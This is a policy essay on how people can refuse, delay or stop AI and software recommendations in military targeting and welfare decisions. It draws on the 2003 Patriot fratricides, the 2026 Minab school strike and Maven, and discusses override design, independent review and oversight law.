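When a force sorts targets by stakes, the formula suggests that the low-value ones are, if anything, those it can check with the least loss. Refusing or delaying a strike on a junior militant loses less (L and D are small), while the harm of killing a civilian by mistake is the same whatever rank the software gave him. One of +972 Magazine's sources took the opposite view, arguing that only senior commanders were worth an intelligence officer's time and that with junior militants the army should accept the software's margin of error.

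Another option is to cap the number of recommendations at what reviewers can handle. Twenty people on eight-hour shifts can do 320 half-hour checks a day, so the software would pass on its 320 highest-priority cases and hold the rest. The drawback is that most of the held cases would be sound. But without a cap, any increase in output shortens each check, and no one has to decide that this is acceptable. B. describes the opposite practice, lowering the threshold on a slow day to fill whatever capacity there is. The argument for a cap rests on this arithmetic, and a force would need to test it in exercises.

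Reviewers could also make their own judgement before they see the recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues suggest having people deliberate first, or showing them AI advice only on request, and cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust in advice on healthy meals. But in their own study, participants gave an answer and rated their confidence in it before the robot spoke, and most still changed their minds when it disagreed.

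It may therefore be better to send disagreements to someone else than to ask the same officer to reconsider. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time and an officer working alone is right 80% of the time, on yes-or-no questions where their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they would disagree on 260, which would include 80 of the software's 100 errors. A second reviewer spending half an hour on each disagreement would need 130 hours, compared with 500 hours to review all 1,000 cases. The officer's first judgements would take another 83 hours at five minutes each.

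The other 20 errors go through because the officer and the software make the same mistake. In practice there would be more shared errors, since both may rely on the same outdated image. The strike must also wait for the second reviewer, which is possible only if the officer has the means and authority to delay it.

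## How an operator can refuse, delay or stop a recommendation

An override is any refusal, change or suspension of a recommendation by an operator or overseer, so delaying a strike counts as one. A screen with only an "approve" and a "reject" button doesn't let the operator change or suspend a recommendation. An officer who suspects that a targeted warehouse stores flour may not want to reject the strike for good, but wants someone to call the aid agency before the aircraft leaves.

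### Five forms of override

| Override | What the operator does | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Refuses the recommendation | Authority to refuse, and a record that stops the same recommendation from returning through another office |
| Amend | Changes part of it, such as the time of a strike or the size of a debt | Software that recalculates everything that depends on the change |
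| Hold | Suspends it until more evidence arrives | A rule that nothing happens meanwhile, a person who gets the evidence, and a date for the decision |
| Escalate | Passes it to someone more senior or more expert | A superior whom the operator can reach, with time to look at the case |
| Abort | Stops the action after approval | A gap between approval and effect, and a working link to whoever is carrying it out |

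A rejection often doesn't carry over when the software runs again. Suppose an officer rejects a strike on a warehouse on Monday because most of the trucks counted there were going to a dairy. On Tuesday the software runs again with the same truck count, and a different officer approves the strike. To prevent this, the software has to attach the rejection to both the warehouse and the faulty count, and show it to everyone who opens the target folder.

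Amending a recommendation can introduce new errors. If an officer moves a strike from 2 a.m. to noon, the old estimate of civilian harm no longer holds. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, give an invented example of how software should handle an amendment. A target is about to move, so an analyst asks for a new plan using only the forces already in place. The only available munition has a larger blast radius. The software shows this along with a new harm estimate, which the commander and a military lawyer can weigh against the risk that the target escapes.

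A hold delays an automatic action only if it also suspends the deadline. For example, if a payment stops automatically on the first of the month unless a caseworker closes the file, marking the file "awaiting payslips" does not prevent the claimant's payment from stopping.

After approving a recommendation, an operator can abort it only before it is carried out. A benefits agency that makes a decision at 2 p.m. and sends its letters at 6 p.m. has four hours to cancel, but an artillery crew can't recall a shell it has fired. Because Maven passes fire orders to artillery automatically once a human approves, the time to abort may be very short unless developers build in a delay.

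### The Patriot accidents of 2003

US Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, destroyed two friendly aircraft in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although their crews had several ways to refuse or stop an attack. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked with the system on and off for more than 35 years, explains these controls. In semi-automatic mode, a battery fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

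The first accident happened shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, when a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The Patriot software recognized hostile missiles partly by their flight path and partly by their failure to answer an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, were very broad because they were based on missile models from all over the world. The Tornado's flight path met those criteria as it began its descent.

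The crew saw a symbol showing an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. Their IFF query got no answer, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

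The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. According to the Ministry of Defence, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if they had waited. A short delay would therefore probably have saved the Tornado. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the symbol had been right, waiting might have got the crew killed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command concluded the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement.

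Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the accident, but that the accident might not have happened if other systems had worked. The British inquiry supports the second point, finding that a working IFF reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley writes that they left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could leave until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the software was still in automatic mode, so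 making the launchers ready caused one to fire. Its missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 at the false track's location, and the missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Official investigators were harsher, finding that two batteries misidentified the jet and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, though the published summary didn't explain how. The summary took more than 20 months to come out, according to a newspaper report by Thomas Ricks in the AI Incident Database.

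The standby rule was a sensible safeguard, but its control was badly designed because one order both prepared the launchers and authorized the shot. The officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. Drawing on other cases, CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends consistent design and clear notice to existing users when a system departs from it. The Patriot crews needed that notice because commanders had changed what "ready" did in the middle of a war.

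The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found three main shortfalls. The encrypted mode of the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Patriot, ships and radar aircraft shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone." Patriot's design and operation were also largely automatic, and better suited to heavy missile attacks than to airspace with many friendly aircraft. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

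Of the 11 targets the batteries engaged, two, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. The error rate seems tiny only when measured against all 41,000 sorties, where it is one wrongful shootdown in 20,500. A crew member looking at the missile symbol needed the 18% figure, but training that stressed the system's reliability gave them no reason to think of it.

The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success, since all nine engagements of enemy missiles appear to have worked. Hawley reports that the Air Force had already gone further after the second accident, taking away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so this override in effect took Patriot out of the war, though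 luckily no more missiles came.

Hawley writes that the Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software. Other systems can make the same mistake. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both pilots ejected safely.

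### Choices that decide whether people use an override

If the operator does nothing, Patriot holds fire in semi-automatic mode but fires in automatic mode. In the earlier example, an office has 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and its reviewers catch 30% of the errors they look at and mistakenly refuse 5% of the sound cases. Suppose now that nobody gets to 20% of the cases in time.

| If nobody responds | Wrong actions | Sound actions lost or delayed |
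|---|---|---|
| The action goes ahead | 76 | 36 |
| Nothing happens | 56 | 216 |

Requiring a "yes" prevents 20 wrong actions and blocks 180 sound ones. If those 180 never happen, the rule is worthwhile only if a wrong action is more than nine times as bad as a missed one. But for benefit reviews and strikes on fixed buildings, most of the 180 are only delayed until someone gets to them, which does far less harm. Under a mass missile attack, delayed actions are lost, and Hawley accepts that a battery may then need its automatic mode.

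Paperwork can also bias operators toward approval. Suppose approving a recommendation takes 20 seconds and refusing one requires a four-minute form. A caseworker who refuses ten recommendations out of 100 spends 40 minutes on those ten and 30 minutes on the other 90. An office can reduce this bias by asking for a short reason either way, or by letting operators put a case on hold without a reason and asking for one only when they reject the recommendation.

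A second approver helps if the two people check independently. Suppose each catches 30% of errors and mistakenly refuses 5% of correct recommendations. If either can stop the action, together they catch 51% of errors but refuse almost 10% of correct recommendations. The gain shrinks if the second person sees that the first has approved, or if both look at the same outdated image. Two Patriot batteries misidentified the same F/A-18, so their agreement did not show that the identification was correct.

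Warnings are easy to ignore, and those reportedly raised before the strike on the school in Minab didn't stop it. A gate blocks the action until someone meets a condition, such as checking the no-strike list within the past 24 hours. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) describes a hospital trial of a similar measure, a near-total block on prescribing two drugs that interact dangerously when taken together. The trial included 1,981 clinicians, who dropped the order 57% of the time with the block and 14% without it. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A targeting gate would probably need an emergency bypass that logs the name of the officer who used it.

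Operators also need to know that refusing won't damage their careers. A refusal is visible at once, and if the target was real, everyone may learn that the operator was wrong. A wrong approval may never be discovered, because nobody may find out what was in the building that was struck. An operator who thinks only about their own record therefore has a reason to approve. An organization could promise not to punish honest refusals that turn out to be mistaken, and bar managers from ranking staff by how often they refuse. There is little evidence that either measure works in targeting or benefits decisions.

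### How often officials override, and how well

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the profile, but did so in only 0.58% of cases (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, 2015). A rate this low would be reasonable if the software were almost always right, but a short computerized questionnaire is unlikely to have misjudged so few people's job prospects.

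Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were more independent. They decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation, with help from a risk score between 1 and 20. For a time, a technical fault gave the software wrong inputs, so some of the scores it showed were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

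The screeners also had the caller's account and the family's records, which may explain why they noticed bad scores. The study measures errors against the correct score rather than what happened to the child, so it shows that people noticed a malfunction but not that their decisions were right. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that, over four years, the county's workers also reduced the disparity between Black and white children in the rate of investigation to 9%, from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced.

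A bail judge who overrides an algorithm's risk score may know something useful about the defendant, or may just have a hunch. It is hard to tell which from court records, because nobody learns whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have behaved well if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops statistical methods to get around this. It finds that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking but uninformative events.

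The bail results complicate the case for making refusal easy. If most overrides are hunches, a demanding form might prevent more bad refusals than good ones. In targeting, the same form might discourage the officer who has found the warehouse on the aid agency's list from refusing. Asking "What information do you have that the software lacks?" seems a reasonable compromise, since the good judges could presumably have answered it and the officer certainly could. The answer should take one line, and an operator who can't answer yet should still be able to hold the case.

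### Does required oversight excuse bad systems?

Green (2022) thinks governments trust these overrides far too much. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examines 41 policies and argues that they share two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility.

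In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score with a secret formula when sentencing, partly because they remained free to disregard it. But that freedom is of little use if judges can't tell when the score is wrong.

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification before the agency could adopt the system.

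One reply is that Green's first claim is too sweeping, since Allegheny's screeners did notice wrong scores and a minority of judges beat the algorithm. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that, to be effective, an overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, adequate access to the facts, self-control, and the right intentions. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the power to wait but lacked most of the facts. On this view, an agency should fix whichever conditions are missing before it gives up on human oversight.

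Another argument for keeping a reviewer applies mainly to war. It would be difficult for the public to approve a targeting system in advance when its details are secret, and the people inside a targeted building cannot appeal the decision to strike it. A reviewer is therefore worth having even if they catch only three errors in ten.

Neither reply refutes Green's second claim, about what agencies use oversight to excuse. Reviewers who catch 30% of errors cut a 10% error rate only to about 7.6%. An agency that considers 10% unacceptable should hesitate to accept 7.6% just because a person signed each decision. Meeting Green's demand for evidence is also a small burden compared with the harm, since an agency can measure how many errors its reviewers catch before it relies on them.

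### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Article 26 requires organizations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

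These are good requirements, and several match the conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose. But Article 14 sets no minimum review time, and it doesn't specify whether a recommendation takes effect if the operator doesn't respond, or what an agency should do if its staff override 0.58% of recommendations. Like the Act's logging rules, it will not apply to benefits systems until December 2027 at the earliest, and it does not apply to purely military systems at all.

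The main US military policy, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. ARI, a US policy group, explains that the directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which need a person to select the target. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover decision-support systems that analyse intelligence, propose targets or rank plans. Maven can therefore recommend a target and the weapon for it without falling under the directive, as long as a person approves the strike.

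Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to extend the directive to these systems. Among other changes, they would require legal reviews, logs and careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting. If review took half an hour at each of three stages, 340 targets a day would require 510 hours of work, or about 64 people working eight-hour shifts. They would also preserve the model's written reasoning for audit, although such reasoning can omit what influenced the answer.

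Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems may need different rules. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, compares the two. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack at once, while the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if someone acts on it. Decision support therefore seems easier to override, but Blanchard and Bruun note that it is used in more of the targeting process, including drawing up target lists. An officer who refuses one strike does not change the rest of the list.

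Blanchard and Bruun add that the distinction can be unclear in practice. They think the evidence could justify bringing decision support into existing international talks on autonomous weapons, starting separate talks, or taking no special approach. They ask states to consider whether separate talks are needed.

In the US Congress, the most developed proposal is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill for fiscal year 2027, which the committee finished in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene, end an operation and take manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses, which could reveal a problem like the Tornado's before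 anyone died.

The draft draws mainly on a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It also incorporates much of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly to keep human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

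The debate was still open in late October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put robust limits in the final bill. How much the bill helps people challenge recommendations depends largely on whether it covers software such as Maven as well as weapons. Requiring a record of the logic behind a target would give a challenger something to examine, but requiring a stop control would add little where the operator can already click "reject".

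ARI proposes requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to form a basic picture of a situation, and that extra time brings diminishing returns after about seven. Commanders could waive the requirement if they notified Congress, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt.

To support its five-second minimum, ARI states that the operator in the Tornado accident had less than ten seconds. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, and its inquiry had the crew's recorded data from the aircraft and witness statements from both countries. The accident is therefore a poor argument for the minimum, since the Patriot crew had roughly twelve times that long and the exemption would probably have covered them anyway. ARI calls its minimum a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee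 of it. It would be a very weak precondition for approving a target list, because a single officer spending five seconds on each target could approve 340 in under half an hour without opening a folder.

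## Getting an objection to the person who decides

An officer can refuse a strike only if they have a reason to doubt it, and that reason may be in someone else's files. On 28 February 2026, a US strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. A US official told AP (2026) anonymously that an American analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike.

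### What happened at Minab

The school shared a walled compound with a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). AP found that the building had once been part of the base, and that Iran had fenced it off and converted it more than a decade ago. US records still listed it as a military site.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report, dates the analyst's note to 2019. The analyst entered it in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the images they used were seven years old.

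Commanders also had a more general warning. Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that critical databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

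It is unclear whether CENTCOM asked the intelligence agencies to vet the site, a step that was optional. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes former officers who say reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

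According to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), US officials said the first strikes on Iran came at 9:45 a.m. local time, and the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later. Witnesses quoted by the monitoring group Airwars (2026) said it was hit about half an hour after that. By the time the school was hit, the teachers had heard about the bombing of Tehran and were phoning parents to collect their children.

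The more careful counts of the dead range from 156 to 168. Airwars has identified 157 by name, 123 of them children, and the local prosecutor lowered an earlier official figure from 168 to 156. Among higher counts, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths in March, and Cohen cites Iranian state media for a total of 182.

According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the US had targeted the school building intentionally, and rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the base had hit it by accident. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. Whether or not it was, aiming at the building is consistent with the reports that US records listed it as a military site.

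Within a week, the first two stages of the damage assessment indicated that the US was responsible, according to Cohen's sources. In a third stage, analysts usually review all the relevant intelligence to establish what happened. As of early July, nobody had ordered that stage, which the sources called unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official disagreed, saying that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two couldn't run at the same time, but one of the sources said they could have.

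The investigator submitted findings to CENTCOM in April, and the official said they had been delayed since then because they needed further examination. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold them until after the November midterm elections (cited in EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). As of the last report, on 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

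Much of this account comes from anonymous officials, and some of it is second-hand. But several news organizations with their own sources agree that the record was old and that the analyst's finding never reached the people choosing targets.

### Whether AI chose the school

The sources in Albergotti's March article for Semafor blamed people, not AI. They said the compound was probably on a list the US had compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than analysts can.

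A later Bloomberg investigation reports a larger role for AI. According to EconoTimes's summary, people involved in the internal review said that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day and that some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Klare writes that the site was on an AI-generated target list, but calls AI's role in the strike unclear. CENTCOM declined to comment on it. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, which doesn't contradict Bloomberg's report.

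These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People may have left the building mislabeled for years before Maven put it on a list that other people trusted. In that case, Semafor's sources are right about where the error began, but Albergotti is too generous to AI, because the software in use at the time worked from the wrong label and didn't catch it.

The harder question is whether staff would have checked the site more carefully if a person had proposed it. The investigators' interviews might help answer that, but they have not been published. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with the Kabul strike and the 2015 strike on the hospital in Kunduz. The Kunduz strike killed at least 42 people two years before Project Maven began.

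### Attaching the objection to the target

In 2019, the analyst couldn't have raised the objection with the person who would approve the strike, because that decision was still seven years away. Telling a supervisor might not have helped either, since the supervisor could have changed jobs by then. An objection like this has to stay in the target's folder, where anyone who opens the folder later will see it.

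The military's databases make this difficult. The main one, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder. Its replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. A better arrangement might work like this:

1. Every building has a permanent identifier tied to its coordinates, so that software can match notes from different databases even if they use different names.
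2. Anyone who works with intelligence on the building can file an objection, with the evidence and its date.
3. The objection appears in the target folder and on every list that includes the building.
4. A named person has to answer it, and can close it only by giving a reason.
5. Until then, nobody can treat the target as validated.

The identifier should refer to a single building, not a whole compound. At Minab, satellite images showed at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, according to a Reuters investigation in The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. If one record covers everything along such a line, an officer may assume that a note about a school refers to another building.

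An objection can also be misread if its wording is vague. An analyst who writes "possible school" may mean a 30% chance, but the targeting officer might read it as 5%. If the office requires an 80% probability that a target is military, a 30% chance of a school rules out the strike, while a 5% chance may not. A 2022 Pentagon plan required the Joint Staff to standardize the terms for levels of certainty. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the Joint Staff's work on these terms did not meet the plan's intent. The Joint Staff wanted that conclusion deleted.

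Under step five, a weak objection can delay action on a sound target. For fixed sites, this should be tolerable if someone has to answer the objection within a few days. For a target that appears during the fighting, the commander would need the power to close the objection at once, but would have to sign the reason for doing so.

### Validation that expires

A target's validation should lapse after a set period unless someone renews it with new evidence. The period has to run from the date of the newest observation, because a 2019 image reviewed again in 2026 still shows the target only as it was in 2019.

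As a rough illustration, suppose that 1% of the military buildings on a list change to civilian use each year. After seven years, about 68 in every 1,000 have changed (1 − 0.99⁷ = 6.8%). If observations can be at most a year old, no more than ten in every 1,000 will have changed since they were last observed, and a 90-day limit reduces that to two or three. A force could set a longer limit for a remote radar station than for a building at the edge of a town.

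At Minab, though, the age of the images may not have been the main problem. If they were seven years old, they dated from about 2019, and by AP's account Iran had converted the building before then, so they probably already showed the school. Albergotti reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared newer images with older ones.

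A reviewer who opens a folder labelled "naval facility" and sees a walled compound will probably conclude that nothing has changed. Renewal should require more than a new image. For example, someone who doesn't know the target could be shown the image without its label and asked what the building is. If the answer is "perhaps a school", the folder would go back for investigation. Trying this on a sample of old targets would take little effort.

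### Why repeated checks of one image add little

Staff reportedly reviewed the Minab building several times. Repeated checks are reassuring, but their value depends on whether they can fail separately.

Suppose a list contains 1,000 wrong targets and each check catches 90% of them. The first check misses 100. If the second check is independent of the first, it catches 90 of those and leaves ten. But the first reviewer may have missed those 100 because the image didn't show what the buildings were. A second reviewer with the same image will then miss all 100 again, as will a tenth. In general,

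P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If two checks each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, the share that both miss is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they have the same blind spot, it is 10%. In between, it is 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9, where ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

| Second check | Wrong targets left out of 1,000 |
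|---|---|
| Catches 90%, independent (ρ = 0) | 10 |
| Catches 90%, partly shares the blind spot (ρ = 0.5) | 55 |
| Catches 90%, same blind spot (ρ = 1) | 100 |
| Catches only 70%, independent | 30 |

The last row shows that a worse check can be more useful if it relies on different evidence. An internet search is a crude way to identify a building, but it doesn't depend on a satellite image. The Minab school had a website and had been online for years. Even a scan of Iranian business listings found it, according to Reuters reporting that Albergotti cites.

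The number of signatures in a target folder can mislead a commander. Five reviews of one image may be much weaker evidence than two reviews that used different sources, even though they look stronger. The folder should show how many separate sources support the target and whether each reviewer had seen the earlier conclusions.

### Warnings that block

CENTCOM's commanders reportedly had warnings but could proceed without resolving them. Turning each warning into a block could fix this, but old data may be so common that a block would stop much of the campaign.

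If 600 of the 1,000 targets planned for the first day had such a warning, commanders would be under great pressure to bypass the block. But 38 people could refresh those 600 in one working day, at half an hour each, and planners probably had months to do it for the fixed sites.

A block on targets with outdated intelligence should allow a bypass, because war sometimes starts sooner than planned and surprise matters a great deal on the first day. But each target should need its own signature, since it is harder to sign for a particular building next to the words "newest image: seven years old" than to approve a whole list despite "some outdated intelligence". The person signing should not be responsible for filling the list. With 600 warnings, that person would soon be signing without reading, so the block works only if staff keep most records current beforehand.

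### Red teams and the civilian-harm program

Ordinary reviewers ask whether a target meets the standard. A red team works independently of the planners and looks for other explanations of the same evidence, including from an adversary's point of view. For Minab, its task would have been to argue that the building was not a naval facility, and searching for the school's website would have been a natural first step.

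The Pentagon's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm called for red teams to help keep forces from misidentifying targets. The Army restarted its red-team school and held the first course in the autumn of 2023. In May 2026, the DoD Inspector General reported that the Army had since stopped all its work on civilian harm, including funding for the instructors.

By February 2025, the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the wider plan's objectives and partly completed four. It had fully met none by the end of September 2025, when the plan was due to finish. Some of the delay came from slow hiring and from a steering committee that didn't assign responsibility for the actions until December 2024. In February 2025, two senior officials proposed drastic cuts. The defense secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but staff left anyway, and the Army stopped funding a database of civilian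 harm that had been on track for use that October.

The Joint Staff disputed parts of this, saying that one objective had been complete by December 2024 and that the Pentagon's components still met their legal duties. The inspector general replied that the Joint Staff had provided no further evidence. The Pentagon's policy chief rejected the recommendation for a plan to ensure compliance with the law.

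The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's civilian protection center shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, and CENTCOM's own team from ten people to one. Wes Bryant, whom the Pentagon pushed out of the center, told AP the cuts also stopped the center's work updating the no-strike lists, which were known to be out of date. Bloomberg's sources said civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked this partly to the cuts.

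The evidence doesn't show that the cuts caused the strike. The record was already wrong in 2019 and stayed wrong while the program grew between 2022 and early 2025. The cuts did remove people who might have caught the error. The inspector general measured how much of the plan the Pentagon had carried out, not whether red teams or specialists prevent mistaken strikes. That remains untested, although combatant command officials told the inspector general that losing the staff raises the risk of civilian casualties.

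The cuts also affect objections from outside. US law requires the Pentagon to give the public a way to report civilian casualties. The Intercept reported that when Airwars tried to send evidence from the January 2026 attack on Venezuela to the US command for the region, it learned that the command had no way of handling such reports. The Pentagon told Airwars to send its evidence to the civilian protection center, which by then had nine people.

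### Objections that superiors don't want

Some objections fail because the person who receives them doesn't want to hear them. A dissent channel lets staff take a concern beyond their immediate superiors, for example to a legal adviser or an inspector general. Such a channel would probably have done little for the analyst in 2019, since the reported problem was unconnected software, not fear of speaking up. It might have helped in 2026, if staff knew that their commanders were ignoring warnings about old intelligence.

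To stop a strike, a dissent channel has to lead to someone who can suspend the target before the aircraft or missile leaves. An inspector who replies in three months can only help prevent later mistakes. Staff also have to believe they can use the channel safely. In 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that US strikes had not destroyed Iran's nuclear capabilities, contradicting President Trump. The agency's director later lost his job. A source of Cohen's said one reason for the missing third stage at Minab was that senior leaders didn't want a repeat. The US official gave a different explanation, but either way, analysts will have noticed that the director lost his job.

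Secrecy can also keep a proven objection from the people who need it. Cohen's sources said that CENTCOM had "locked down" what investigators learned from their interviews, so that only a handful of officers could see it. By CENTCOM's totals, about 12,000 of the targets it struck by 6 April were hit after the first day. If other records had the same fault, the officers approving those strikes needed to know quickly. An investigator can reasonably keep witnesses' names and statements confidential, but a short notice such as "do not rely on this database for buildings last checked before 2025" would reveal neither.

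### Using a second machine to check the first

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM has also added more open-source information and strengthened the review of planned targets before a strike.

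Software could catch many civilian sites wrongly listed as targets by comparing every target with public maps, school websites and the notes in other databases, which would take people weeks. If 10 of 1,000 planned targets are really civilian, and the software flags eight of them along with 5% of the other 990, it produces about 58 flags, of which roughly one in seven is correct. Checking each flag for half an hour would take 29 hours in total, compared with 500 hours for the full list, so the software would be well worth using despite the false alarms.

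Reviewers may mistakenly treat the other 942 targets as cleared, although two of them are civilian. All 942 should still get the ordinary check, because a building without a website could be a depot or a small village school that never made one.

The second machine is also likely to repeat the first one's error in some situations:

- It reads the same target folder. A language model that sees the label "IRGC facility" may interpret the walls and gates to fit.
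- It learned from the same labels. If developers train it on a database that lists converted schools as military sites, it will learn to call such buildings military.
- It compares the wrong images. A comparison between 2019 and 2026 might have shown little change at Minab, because the school was already there in 2019. The software would have needed an image from before the conversion.
- Its outside sources are missing or false. Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war, which could make a late search less useful, and an enemy can list an ammunition store online as a school.

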